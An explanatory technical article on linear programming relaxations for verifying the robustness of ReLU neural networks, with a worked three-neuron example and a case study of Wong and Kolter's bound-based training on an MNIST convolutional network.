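# Linear programming relaxations for neural network verification: cost on convolutional networks and looseness on large input sets

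## Bounding a neural network's output with linear programming

Neural network verification means proving that a network's output has a stated property for every input in a given set. The usual example is an image classifier, which can assign an image to the wrong class after a change too small for a person to notice. Researchers call such altered images adversarial examples. Testing can find them but cannot show that none exist, because even a tiny neighbourhood of one image contains far too many images to test.

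Linear programming is a standard tool for bounding a neural network's output. A linear program is the problem of minimizing a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities, and algorithms can solve it in polynomial time. Most neural networks are linear apart from one simple kind of unit, and a few linear inequalities can replace each of these units. Solving the resulting program gives a guaranteed bound.

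The method has two separate limits. Even a small convolutional network requires thousands of linear programs per image, and the bounds get looser as the input set or the network grows. A faster solver reduces the time each program takes, and a faster procedure can reduce the number of programs, but the bounds usually remain somewhat loose even when every program is solved exactly.

### The verification problem

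A network with n layers takes an input x, also written h₀. Layer k computes zₖ = Wₖhₖ₋₁ + bₖ, where the matrix Wₖ and the vector bₖ hold the trained weights and biases. The entries of zₖ are called pre-activations. Each hidden layer then applies the ReLU (rectified linear unit) to every entry, giving hₖ = max(0, zₖ). The last layer has no ReLU, so its outputs are the entries of zₙ. These are the class scores, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score.

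The input set is usually an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, which contains all points that differ from a given image by at most ε in every coordinate. This set is a box with sides of length 2ε. If pixels must lie between 0 and 1, a verifier can add that constraint too, since it is also linear.

Let t be the correct class and j a rival. The margin against j is the score of t minus the score of j. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, define a network as robust on an input set if every margin is positive at every point of the set. A verifier therefore needs to determine whether the smallest margin over all inputs and rivals is positive. With ten classes, it typically runs nine minimisations, one per rival. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian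 Decomposition*, note that any property built from linear inequalities on the outputs with "and" and "or" can be encoded as extra layers of the network, so that it too can be verified by checking the sign of a minimum.

If the true label is unknown and t is the class that the network predicts, a robustness proof shows that the prediction is constant over the box, but that prediction may be wrong.

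### Why the exact minimum is hard to find

Every condition in this minimisation is linear except the equalities h = max(0, z). These equalities make the set of values that the network can take nonconvex, because the points (−1, 0) and (1, 1) lie on the graph of the ReLU but their midpoint (0, ½) does not. On a nonconvex set, a local search can stop at a local minimum that is higher than the global minimum. The alternative is to solve a separate problem for each combination of ReLU states. Each ReLU is either active (z positive, h = z) or inactive (h = 0), and fixing every state leaves a linear program, but N undecided ReLUs have 2ᴺ combinations of states.

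No known method avoids this growth in the worst case. Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. This means that a computer can check evidence for a counterexample in polynomial time, and that a polynomial-time method for this problem would give one for every other problem whose "yes" answers can be checked that quickly. The literature generally credits the result to Katz and colleagues, in *Reluplex* (2017), but Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found flaws in the original proof and repaired them. The original proof used the input vector as the evidence, without showing that its numbers are short enough to check in polynomial time. Sälzer and Lange instead used the list of active and inactive ReLUs, since a linear program can then determine whether a counterexample matches that list.

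The hardness proof translates a logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle has p true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, each containing three variables or their negations. A solution assigns values to the variables so that at least one of the three parts of every clause is true. The network has one input xᵢ between 0 and 1 for each variable. Two ReLUs per variable compute max(0, ½ − xᵢ) + max(0, xᵢ − ½), which reaches its maximum of ½ only when xᵢ is 0 or 1. One further ReLU per clause gives 0 if the clause is satisfied and 1 if all three of its parts are false. The output is the sum of the variable terms minus the sum of the clause terms. It can reach p/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is satisfied, which requires the puzzle to have a solution. The network has one hidden layer and one output, and its input set is the box of radius ½ around the point whose coordinates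 all equal ½.

A network is safe if no counterexample exists, so deciding safety belongs to coNP, the counterpart of NP. In *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) proved that the problem is coNP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output, on any input set that contains an open region, however small. Shrinking the radius of the input set therefore doesn't make the worst case easy, though it helps a great deal on typical networks.

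Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that deciding whether a network's output is ever positive is NP-hard even for networks with a single input, if the number of layers can grow. They also proved that approximating a network's largest output to within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard.

### The triangle relaxation

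A relaxation replaces the nonconvex set with a larger convex one, so it may not find the exact minimum. Suppose we already have lower and upper bounds l and u on one pre-activation z that hold for every input in the set. We explain later how to find these intermediate bounds.

If u ≤ 0, the ReLU is inactive over the whole interval and h = 0. If l ≥ 0, it is active over the whole interval and h = z. In both cases the neuron is stable, and the program can include the exact equation because it is linear. Only an unstable neuron, with l < 0 < u, needs a relaxation.

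Over such an interval the graph runs from (l, 0) along the axis to (0, 0) and then up to (u, u). The smallest convex region that contains it is the triangle with those three corners, and its sides give three inequalities:

- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The third constraint bounds h above by the line through (l, 0) and (u, u). It is valid only for unstable neurons. If l > 0, it would contradict h ≥ z at z = l, so stable neurons get their own equations.

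*Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) introduced these inequalities to verification. Ehlers combined them with a logic solver that searched through combinations of active and inactive ReLUs, using the linear program to rule out large groups of combinations at once. Later authors used the relaxation by itself. It is called the "Planet relaxation", after Ehlers's solver, or the "triangle relaxation", the term in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019).

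The size of the error follows from the third inequality. For a given z, the relaxed h can exceed the true value by the height of the slanted line above the ReLU. To the left of zero this height is u(z − l)/(u − l), which rises with z. To the right it is u(z − l)/(u − l) − z = −l(u − z)/(u − l), which falls. The peak is at z = 0, where the height is

−ul/(u − l).

For a symmetric interval from −r to r, the peak error is r²/(2r) = r/2. It is much smaller for a lopsided interval of the same width. For example, the peak error is 0.5 for the interval from −1 to 1 and 0.095 for the interval from −0.1 to 1.9.

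For an interval with centre c and half-width r, the neuron is unstable when r exceeds |c|, and its peak error is then (r² − c²)/2r. With c = 1, there is no error up to r = 1. The peak error is 0.75 at r = 2 and 1.875 at r = 4, so doubling the interval's width multiplies the error by 2.5. A larger radius ε widens the intervals, which turns some stable neurons unstable and enlarges the triangles of those that were already unstable. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, still give these two effects as the reason verifiers based on linear relaxations weaken as the radius grows.

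The error is also one-sided, since the relaxed h can lie above the true ReLU but never below it. In a network with a single hidden layer, a neuron's relaxation therefore loosens the bound only if raising h lowers the margin, because the minimisation then pushes h up to the slanted line. If raising h increases the margin, h stays on the true graph and the triangle adds no error.

### The whole program

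Putting the pieces together for one rival class j, the linear program is to minimise the margin, entry t of zₙ minus entry j of zₙ, over all values of the variables x, zₖ and hₖ that satisfy:

- x⁰ᵢ − ε ≤ xᵢ ≤ x⁰ᵢ + ε for every coordinate i of the input, where x⁰ is the given image
- zₖ = Wₖhₖ₋₁ + bₖ for every layer k, with h₀ = x
- h = 0 for every hidden neuron with u ≤ 0
- h = z for every hidden neuron with l ≥ 0
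- h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l) for every unstable neuron

Each hidden neuron adds two variables, one equation for its pre-activation, and either one more equation or three inequalities. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) presents a program of the same form, so the basic construction has changed little in nine years.

Every input in the box, run through the real network, produces values of z and h that satisfy all the constraints above. The program therefore minimises over everything the network can do, plus some combinations of values that it cannot produce, so its minimum is never higher than the true smallest margin. If the program's minimum is positive, the true smallest margin is positive too. A positive minimum for every rival proves robustness.

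A negative result does not prove that a counterexample exists, because the point at which the program reaches its minimum may combine values of h that no single input can produce. A verifier can run the x from that point through the network. If some margin is negative there, x is a counterexample. Otherwise the problem is "unknown", the term used in *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025). Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, explain that a system using such a test to flag suspicious images misses no adversarial example within the radius but may also flag harmless images.

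The relaxation gap is the difference between the linear program's minimum and the network's true minimum output. The triangle is the tightest convex region for a single ReLU, but using it for every ReLU does not give the tightest convex region for the whole network. This limit applies to all layer-by-layer relaxations.

### Where the intermediate bounds come from

Writing the linear program requires bounds l and u on the pre-activation of every hidden neuron. These are easy to compute for the first layer, where each pre-activation is a weighted sum of inputs that vary independently. It can therefore differ from its value at the given image by up to ε times the sum of the absolute weights, in either direction. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, point out that no method can improve on these first-layer bounds.

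From the second layer on, the inputs to a neuron are no longer independent, and finding its exact range is the original hard problem again on a shorter network. The remedy is to relax that problem as well:

1. Compute l and u for the first layer and write down its triangles.
2. For each neuron in the second layer, minimise its pre-activation z subject to the input box and the first layer's constraints, then maximise it. The two results are its l and u.
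3. Write down the second layer's triangles, and continue in the same way to the last hidden layer.
4. Solve the program for each margin.

This requires solving two linear programs for each hidden neuron after the first layer. A ten-class network with 1,000 such neurons needs 2,000 programs for its intermediate bounds and nine for its margins. The programs grow with depth, since the program for a neuron in the fifth layer includes the constraints of all four earlier layers. Programs within a layer are independent and can be solved in parallel, but the layers must be processed in order. Salman and colleagues remark that practical networks can have millions of neurons and so may require solving millions of these programs.

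Errors accumulate through the same recursion. Loose bounds in the second layer enlarge its triangles, which widens the ranges that the linear programs find for the third layer, and so on to the output. The triangle for a narrower interval always fits inside the triangle for a wider one, so tightening the intermediate bounds never makes the output bounds worse.

The intermediate bounds need not come from a linear program, because the proof requires only that they be valid. De Palma and colleagues describe the common compromise, which is to compute them with a fast method and keep the slower relaxation for the output. For each neuron, Tjeng and colleagues started with a quick estimate and solved linear programs only if the estimate left the neuron unstable. On a small convolutional classifier of handwritten digits, trained for robustness, this cut the average time for computing bounds from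 7.66 to 3.44 seconds. Ehlers instead used more computation. After obtaining new bounds for every neuron, one can rebuild the program with smaller triangles and solve everything again, as often as one likes.

### Convolutional layers

The program also applies to convolutional layers, because it does not require every neuron to connect to every neuron in the previous layer. In a convolutional layer, each neuron computes a weighted sum over a small patch of the image, using the same few weights, called a filter, for every patch. This is still a linear map, and its matrix Wₖ is sparse, with the same weights repeated across rows. For a 3 × 3 filter on a black-and-white image of 28 × 28 pixels, each row of Wₖ has at most nine nonzero entries out of 784. Ehlers therefore treated convolutional layers as ordinary linear nodes that share weights.

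Weight sharing reduces the number of parameters but not the number of linear programs, so a convolutional network with few parameters can still be a large verification problem. If the layer produces one value per pixel, those nine weights generate 784 pre-activations, each with its own bounds l and u over the input set and possibly its own triangle relaxation.

The linear program can also include other common components. Average pooling and the shortcut connections of residual networks are linear, and so is batch normalisation after training. Max pooling, which outputs the largest of several values, is nonlinear, so Ehlers relaxed it with inequalities. Ehlers described these as the tightest possible linear ones, but Salman and colleagues observe that they are not the best convex relaxation.

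### Other ways to bound or decide

Linear programming sits in the middle of a range of methods that trade tightness against cost.

The **interval bounds** method computes a range for each neuron, one layer at a time, using only the ranges from the previous layer. This takes little more computation than running the network, but it ignores that neurons depend on the same input. For example, if two identical neurons each range from 0 to 1, their difference is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives it a range of −1 to 1.

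**Bound propagation** tracks linear functions instead of plain ranges. It encloses each unstable ReLU between one line above and one line below. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) gives the lower bound as h ≥ αz for some α between 0 and 1. The method then substitutes these lines backwards through the layers until only the input is left, without using a solver. The resulting bound is valid but usually looser than the linear program's, because it corresponds to a feasible but not necessarily optimal point of the program's dual. According to Chiu and colleagues, such methods scale to networks with millions of neurons.

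**Semidefinite relaxation** describes the ReLUs with quadratic constraints, then relaxes those to a condition on a matrix of products of variables. It can capture relations between neurons that are lost when each ReLU is relaxed separately with a triangle. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) extended the method to arbitrary ReLU networks in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* and obtained tighter bounds than earlier relaxations. The method takes a lot of computation, and Chiu and colleagues put its practical limit at about 10,000 neurons.

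**Mixed-integer programming** gives an exact verifier, meaning one that always decides the property if it has enough time. Tjeng and colleagues give each unstable ReLU a variable a that must be 0 or 1 and impose h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ ua and h ≤ z − l(1 − a). These constraints force h = 0 when a = 0 and h = z when a = 1. Letting a take any value between 0 and 1 turns this exact encoding into the triangle, because a suitable a then exists for the last two inequalities exactly when h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

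**Branch and bound** splits a problem into parts, bounds each part, and repeats until it has proved every part or found a counterexample. It can cut the input box into smaller boxes or split on an unstable neuron, with z ≤ 0 in one part and z ≥ 0 in the other. Lu and Kumar (2019) note in *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* that splitting on a neuron removes its relaxation, since the ReLU is linear in each part. The number of parts can double with each additional neuron, so a bound tight enough to prove a part early avoids all further splits of that part.

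## A three-neuron network worked by hand

A network with two inputs and three ReLUs is small enough to solve on paper, both exactly and with the triangle relaxation, so the error of the relaxation can be read off at every radius. The given point is x = (0, 0), and the inputs x₁ and x₂ each range over [−ε, ε]. The network computes:

- h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ + 1)
- h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂ + 1)
- q = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − 4.2)
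- margin = 2 − 10q

At the given point, h₁ and h₂ both equal 1, the third neuron is inactive, and the margin is 2. The margin stays at 2 until h₁ + h₂ passes 4.2 and falls to zero when the sum reaches 4.4. Proving robustness on the box therefore means proving that h₁ + h₂ stays below 4.4.

*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) illustrates bound propagation on a toy network with nearly the same first layer, which computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ without the added 1. Those pre-activations are centred on zero, so both neurons are unstable at every radius above zero. Adding 1 keeps them stable on small boxes, so the reader can see where the error begins.

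### The true maximum

When both first-layer neurons are active, x₂ cancels and h₁ + h₂ = 2x₁ + 2, which is at most 2 + 2ε. When only one is active, the sum equals that neuron's pre-activation, which is at most 1 + 2ε. When neither is active, the sum is 0. The true maximum is therefore 2 + 2ε, which the network reaches at x = (ε, 0), among other points.

We can check the maximum of h₁ + h₂ at the corners of the input box, because the sum is a convex function of the inputs and a convex function on a box attains its maximum at a corner. At (ε, ε) the two neurons give 1 + 2ε and 1, which again add up to 2 + 2ε. Checking every corner is impractical for a 784-pixel image, whose box has 2⁷⁸⁴ of them. It could also miss the worst case in a deep network, because the margin usually lacks the curvature that would guarantee finding it at a corner.

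### Where the gap opens

Each first-layer pre-activation ranges from 1 − 2ε to 1 + 2ε. Up to ε = 0.5 the lower end is not negative, so both neurons are stable and the linear program for h₁ + h₂ is exact. Beyond 0.5 both become unstable at once, with l = 1 − 2ε, u = 1 + 2ε and u − l = 4ε. The slanted side of the triangle then bounds each neuron from above. Adding the two inequalities gives

h₁ + h₂ ≤ (1 + 2ε)(z₁ + z₂ − 2 + 4ε)/4ε = (1 + 2ε)(2x₁ + 4ε)/4ε.

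The right-hand side is largest at x₁ = ε, where it equals 1.5 + 3ε. The program can reach this value because its constraints allow both neurons to lie on their slanted lines. The gap is (1.5 + 3ε) − (2 + 2ε) = ε − 0.5.

| ε | Range of each pre-activation | Peak error of each triangle | True maximum of h₁ + h₂ | Linear program's maximum | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 to 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
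| 1 | −1 to 3 | 0.75 | 4 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −3 to 5 | 1.875 | 6 | 7.5 | 1.5 |

At ε = 1 the gap is smaller than the two triangles' combined peak error of 1.5, because the peaks lie at z = 0 and the maximisation pushes the pre-activations well above zero. One of the program's optimal points is x = (1, 0), where both pre-activations equal 2 and the triangles allow h₁ = h₂ = 2.25, while the real network gives 2. Another is the corner (1, 1), where h₁ has the correct value of 3 and h₂ is 1.5 instead of 1.

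Interval arithmetic would give a looser bound of 6 because it doesn't account for z₁ and z₂ both depending on x₂. The linear program's equations include this shared dependence, but each triangle still covers its neuron's full range, even when the other neuron's value implies a narrower one. Salman and colleagues list this loss of correlation within a layer as one source of looseness in all the relaxations they study.

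The triangle relaxation can overestimate a ReLU's output but never underestimate it, so the lower bound is exact. At ε = 1, the smallest value of h₁ + h₂ is 0, reached at x = (−1, 0), and the linear program returns the same value.

For some functions, no choice of weights avoids the gap. In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) proved that no finite ReLU network computing the maximum of two inputs gets exact bounds from the triangle relaxation on every box. For example, a network can compute the maximum as y + max(0, x − y), but on the unit square the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 3/2, while the true maximum is 1. With a single input, every convex piecewise linear function has a network for which the bounds are exact. The gap in the three-neuron network also disappears when x₂ is fixed at 0, because both pre-activations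 then reach their upper ends together at x₁ = ε, where the triangle has no height.

### One layer deeper

The third neuron receives z₃ = h₁ + h₂ − 4.2. At ε = 1 the true range of z₃ is −4.2 to −0.2, so the neuron never activates and the margin is 2 everywhere on the box. A verifier that minimises and maximises z₃ with the linear program gets −4.2 to 0.3, so it has to treat this stable neuron as unstable and give it a triangle. The slanted side of that triangle passes through (0.3, 0.3), so q may reach 0.3 and the lower bound on the margin is 2 − 10 × 0.3 = −1.

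The third triangle adds no error because the program's solution lies at the triangle's upper end, where it touches the true ReLU. All of the error comes from the first layer, which makes the relaxed sum 0.5 too high. The first 0.2 of that raises z₃ from −0.2 to 0 and has no effect on q, but the remaining 0.3 passes through the neuron and the output weight multiplies it by 10.

Increasing the output weight can make the bound arbitrarily loose. With a weight of 1,000 instead of 10, the linear program's bound would be −298, while the true margin would still be 2 at every point of the box. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) proves that for any chosen error there is a ReLU network on which even the tightest layer-by-layer relaxation is off by at least that much.

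The same calculation at other radii gives the smallest margin and its bound as functions of ε:

| Radius | True smallest margin | Linear program's bound |
|---|---|---|
| ε ≤ 0.9 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 < ε ≤ 1.1 | 2 | 29 − 30ε |
| ε > 1.1 | 24 − 20ε | 29 − 30ε |

For ε between 0.5 and 0.9, the first layer's bound is loose, but the margin bound is still exact because the overestimated sum stays below 4.2. Above 0.9, the margin bound falls quickly and reaches zero at ε = 29/30, or about 0.967. The true margin stays positive for every ε below 1.2, so from 29/30 up to 1.2 the network is robust but the linear program cannot prove it. At ε = 1, for instance, the program's optimal input (1, 0) has a true margin of 2, so it is not a counterexample and the answer is "unknown".

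### Splitting the box

Splitting the input box at x₁ = 0 settles the case ε = 1. Each half gets its own bounds and linear programs.

On the right half, where x₁ lies between 0 and 1, both first-layer pre-activations range from 0 to 3. Both neurons are stable, so the program for the sum contains no triangles, and its maximum is exactly 4. On the left half, the pre-activations range from −1 to 2, so both neurons are still unstable and the slanted line is h ≤ 2(z + 1)/3. Adding the two lines gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2(2x₁ + 4)/3, which has a maximum of 8/3 at x₁ = 0. Both maxima are below 4.2, so the third neuron is inactive on each half and the margin is 2 throughout, which completes the proof.

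Oddly, the bound is looser on the left half than on the whole box. The true maximum on the left half is 2 and the bound is 8/3, so the gap is 2/3 rather than 0.5. The proof still works because 8/3 is far below the level at which the third neuron activates. It needed an accurate bound only where the sum is large, and the cut made both neurons stable there.

A cut at x₂ = 0 also works at this radius, but it leaves one stable and one unstable neuron in each half. The bound on the sum is 13/3, so q can reach 2/15 and the margin bound is 2/3 instead of 2. One cut at x₁ = 0 proves the property for every ε below 1.15, while one cut at x₂ = 0 proves it only for ε below 1.025. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on a widely used verifier, describes a naive rule that always cuts the longest edge of the box. Both edges have the same length here, so the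 rule does not distinguish the better cut from the worse one.

Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2021) proved in *Partition-Based Convex Relaxations for Certifying the Robustness of ReLU Neural Networks* that splitting never loosens the overall bound for a network with one hidden layer. Extra inequalities like those in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) can close the gap in this example without splitting.

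### Three causes of looseness

The example puts numbers on the three effects that loosen a bound as the input set or the network grows.

**More neurons become unstable as ε grows.** Below ε = 0.5, the program has no triangles and no error. The two first-layer neurons become unstable at the same radius because they have the same bias and weights of the same size. In general, neurons become unstable at different radii. *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods* (2022) plots the number of unstable neurons in a toy network against the size of the input set. The number rises in steps from zero for a single input.

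The rise can also be abrupt in trained networks. Tjeng and colleagues found that, in a convolutional classifier trained to be robust at a radius of 0.1, the number of ReLUs they could not prove stable rose sharply once the radius passed 0.102. Training had apparently left many neurons only barely stable at a radius of 0.1.

*How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (2023) calls the number of unstable neurons a good indicator of looseness, and reports that it rises with the radius on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. But relaxing more neurons does not always loosen the bound. At ε = 1, a verifier that treats h₁ exactly and relaxes only h₂ gets a maximum of 4.5 for the sum, the same as if it relaxed both, because the whole error of 0.5 at the corner (1, 1) comes from h₂.

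Both first-layer neurons are already unstable at ε = 1, but the gap in h₁ + h₂ still triples from 0.5 to 1.5 when ε increases to 2. This increase comes entirely from the wider pre-activation ranges, which widen the triangles. The gap keeps growing with the radius, while the ratio of the program's maximum to the true maximum approaches 1.5 but never reaches it. Even with this limit on the ratio, the growing gap can prevent a proof that depends on a fixed threshold such as 4.4.

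**Later layers inherit loose bounds.** At ε = 1 the final program can have exactly the same first-layer triangles and give very different answers, depending on the intermediate bounds for the third neuron:

| Source of the bounds on z₃ | Range of z₃ | Bound on the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation | −4.2 to −0.2 | 2 |
| Linear programs | −4.2 to 0.3 | −1 |
| Interval arithmetic | −4.2 to 1.8 | −11.5 |

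In the last row, the slanted line for the third neuron is q ≤ 1.8(z₃ + 4.2)/6, which simplifies to q ≤ 0.3(h₁ + h₂). In the linear program h₁ + h₂ can reach 4.5, so q can reach 1.35. The bound is this loose because a fast method computed the intermediate bounds and the linear program was used only for the output. Fast methods don't always loosen the result this much. In this network, bound propagation gives the same upper bound of 0.3 on z₃ as the linear program, because it uses the same two slanted lines.

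Inherited errors can also make a stable neuron appear unstable. The third neuron is stable up to ε = 1.1, but the linear program treats it as unstable from just above 0.9. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018) measures this effect on a classifier trained on MNIST handwritten digits, at a radius of 0.1, by comparing the average number of unstable ReLUs found by an exact verifier with the number estimated by simple interval arithmetic. In the first layer, both counts are 61.14. In the second, the estimate is 188.44 and the exact count is 185.30, an excess of 1.7%. In the third, the estimate is 69.96 and the exact count is 31.73, so more than half of the neurons that interval arithmetic marks as unstable are stable. A more careful version of interval arithmetic reduces the third-layer estimate to 43.40, which is still 37% too high.

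## A small MNIST convolutional network, 2018: why its linear program was not solved

Wong and Kolter based their robustness proofs on the triangle relaxation, but they ran a solver on the linear program only to check their method. Their main test case, in 2018, was a network that classified MNIST digits. It had two convolutional layers with 16 and 32 channels, a fully connected layer of 100 units and an output layer of ten. Each convolution had a stride of two, so the filter moved two pixels at a time and halved the height and width of the image. It was by far the largest network with proved robustness that they knew of at the time.

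### The size of one program

An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. The first convolution turns it into 16 channels of 14 × 14 values, the second produces 32 channels of 7 × 7, and a fully connected hidden layer follows with 100 units. The hidden layers contain 3,136 + 1,568 + 100 = 4,804 ReLUs. *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (Wong, Metzen and colleagues, 2018) reports the same total for this network, along with 166,406 parameters.

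| Layer | Neurons | Weights | Coefficients in the program | Pixels that affect one neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 3,136 | 256 | up to 50,176 | up to 16 |
| Second convolution | 1,568 | 8,192 | up to 401,408 | up to 100 |
| Fully connected | 100 | 156,800 | 156,800 | 784 |
| Output | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 784 |

With two variables per ReLU, one per pixel and one per class score, the program for a single margin has 10,402 variables.

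The first layer has 16 filters of 4 × 4 weights, or 256 weights in total, but produces 3,136 activations. Weight sharing therefore shrinks the model much more than it shrinks the linear program. The two convolutional layers contain about 5% of the network's weights but 98% of its ReLUs.

Convolution makes the programs for early layers smaller. A second-layer neuron depends on a 4 × 4 patch in each of the 16 first-layer channels, or 256 neurons, which in turn depend on a 10 × 10 patch of pixels. The program for the neuron's intermediate bounds can leave out everything else. But a neuron in the fully connected layer depends on all 1,568 second-layer neurons, and therefore on every pixel, so its program contains almost the whole network.

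The strides also made max pooling unnecessary. Max pooling is harder to relax than a ReLU because its output depends on several uncertain values at once, so a two-dimensional triangle cannot enclose its graph.

### Too many programs to solve

Wong and Kolter judged that solving a linear program by traditional methods for each example and each target class "is not tractable". A program with 10,402 variables is not large for linear programming, and they solved some exactly for comparison. But they wanted to use the bound during training. MNIST has 60,000 training images with nine rival classes each, so a single pass through the data would require 540,000 programs for the margins alone. They trained for 100 passes, and each pass would need new programs because the weights change. Intermediate bounds would add thousands more programs per image. Salman and colleagues later solved programs for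 intermediate bounds on a computer cluster, but only for networks that were already trained.

### A lower bound from one backward pass

Wong and Kolter replaced the solver with a calculation based on the program's dual, a second linear program whose variables are multipliers for the constraints of the first. Multiplying each constraint by its multiplier and adding the results gives an inequality that holds at every feasible point. If the multipliers make the original variables cancel, the inequality gives a lower bound on the margin. The largest such bound is the dual's optimum, which equals the minimum of the original program. Any feasible multipliers give a valid bound, even if they are not optimal.

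For this program, bound propagation finds feasible multipliers layer by layer, starting from the output. The margin is c·zₙ, where the vector c has entry 1 for the correct class, −1 for the rival and 0 elsewhere.

1. Start with v = c, the coefficients of the class scores.
2. Substitute zₙ = Wₙhₙ₋₁ + bₙ. The coefficients of hₙ₋₁ are a = Wₙᵀv, and v·bₙ is a constant.
3. Replace each h by a linear function of its pre-activation z that cannot make the total larger. This gives a new coefficient v for each z:
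   - If the neuron is inactive, v = 0.
   - If it is active, v = a.
   - If it is unstable and a is negative, use the slanted line h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). This gives v = au/(u − l) and subtracts the constant |l||v|.
   - If it is unstable and a is positive, use h ≥ αz for some α between 0 and 1, which gives v = αa.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the input remains, with coefficients a₀. The smallest value of a₀·x over the box is a₀·x⁰ − ε‖a₀‖₁, where ‖a₀‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients.

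The lower bound on the margin is therefore

a₀·x⁰ − ε‖a₀‖₁ + Σ v·b − Σ |l||v|,

where the first sum runs over all layers and the second over unstable neurons with negative v.

Backpropagation also computes gradients by multiplying by transposed weight matrices from the last layer to the first. The two calculations differ at the unstable ReLUs, where backpropagation multiplies by 0 or 1 and this one multiplies by a fraction. Wong and Kolter therefore describe the dual as a second network, almost identical to the backpropagation network, and one backward pass through it gives a guaranteed bound.

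For the three-neuron network at ε = 1, the calculation uses the intermediate bounds from the linear programs. The margin is 2 − 10q, so the coefficient of q is −10. The third neuron ranges from −4.2 to 0.3, so its slanted line has slope 0.3/4.5. Multiplying by this slope gives −10 × 0.3/4.5 = −2/3, which is also the coefficient of both h₁ and h₂. The first two neurons range from −1 to 3, so their coefficients become −2/3 × 3/4 = −1/2. The coefficients of the inputs are then −1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, so the box subtracts 1. The third neuron's bias adds 2.8 and its slanted line subtracts 2.8. In the first layer, the two biases together subtract 1, and the two slanted lines together subtract another 1. The bound is 2 − 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, the same as the linear program's answer.

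No α appears in this example because all the coefficients at unstable neurons are negative. When a coefficient is positive, any α between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound, because αz lies between 0 and z, and h is at least as large as both. With the best α for every neuron, the bound equals the linear program's minimum.

Wong and Kolter set α = u/(u − l) everywhere instead of searching for the best values, which makes the lower line parallel to the slanted upper line. The factor at each neuron then does not depend on the sign of a. This makes the backward pass linear, so the same matrices give the upper and lower bounds of many neurons at once.

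The fixed choice can loosen the bound. In the same small network at ε = 2, both first-layer pre-activations range from −3 to 5, so α = 5/8. The lower bound on h₁ + h₂ is then the minimum of 5/8 × (2x₁ + 2), which is −1.25 at x₁ = −2. Choosing α = 0 gives 0, the true minimum. Solvers that improve the dual iteratively can remove this kind of looseness.

### The remaining cost

The backward pass also needs intermediate bounds. Wong and Kolter compute them with the same method, one layer at a time, treating each hidden neuron as an output.

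Two terms in the formula take a lot of computation. The first, ‖a₀‖₁, requires a separate coefficient for every pixel because the absolute value of a sum is not generally the sum of the absolute values. To get these coefficients, the method sends one vector per input dimension through the network, or 784 vectors for an MNIST image. The second, the sum of |l||v|, requires another pass for each unstable neuron, starting from that neuron's layer.

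Wong and Kolter called this the poorest-scaling part of their approach and considered it completely infeasible for ImageNet. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 input dimensions. According to Wong and colleagues, the worst-case cost grows with the square of the number of hidden units.

### Training on the bound

Every step of the calculation is differentiable, so the bound can replace the usual training objective. For each image, Wong and Kolter computed lower bounds on the nine margins and adjusted the weights to reduce the classification loss at those bounds. At ε = 0.1, training failed to converge from some random starting weights, but it helped to start with ε = 0.05 and increase it over the first 50 passes through the data. Training took about five hours on one graphics card and used between 100 and 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training.

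These are the error rates on MNIST test images at ε = 0.1:

| Network | No attack | Single-step attack | Repeated-step attack | Proved upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.07% | 50.01% | 81.68% | 100% |
| Training on the bound | 1.80% | 3.93% | 4.11% | 5.82% |

The repeated-step attack is projected gradient descent, which changes the image in small steps that increase the loss while keeping it inside the box. The attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case error, and the proof gives an upper bound. The worst-case error is between 4.11% and 5.82% for the robust network. For the ordinary network it is between 81.68% and 100%, so about 18% of the images were still classified correctly under the attack but had no proof of robustness.

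For each image, Wong and Kolter also computed the largest radius at which their method could prove that the prediction stays the same. For correctly classified images, this radius was around 0.007 on the ordinary network and 0.1 on the robust one. The only other proved error bound they could compare with was 35%, which Raghunathan and colleagues had obtained with a semidefinite method limited to two-layer networks.

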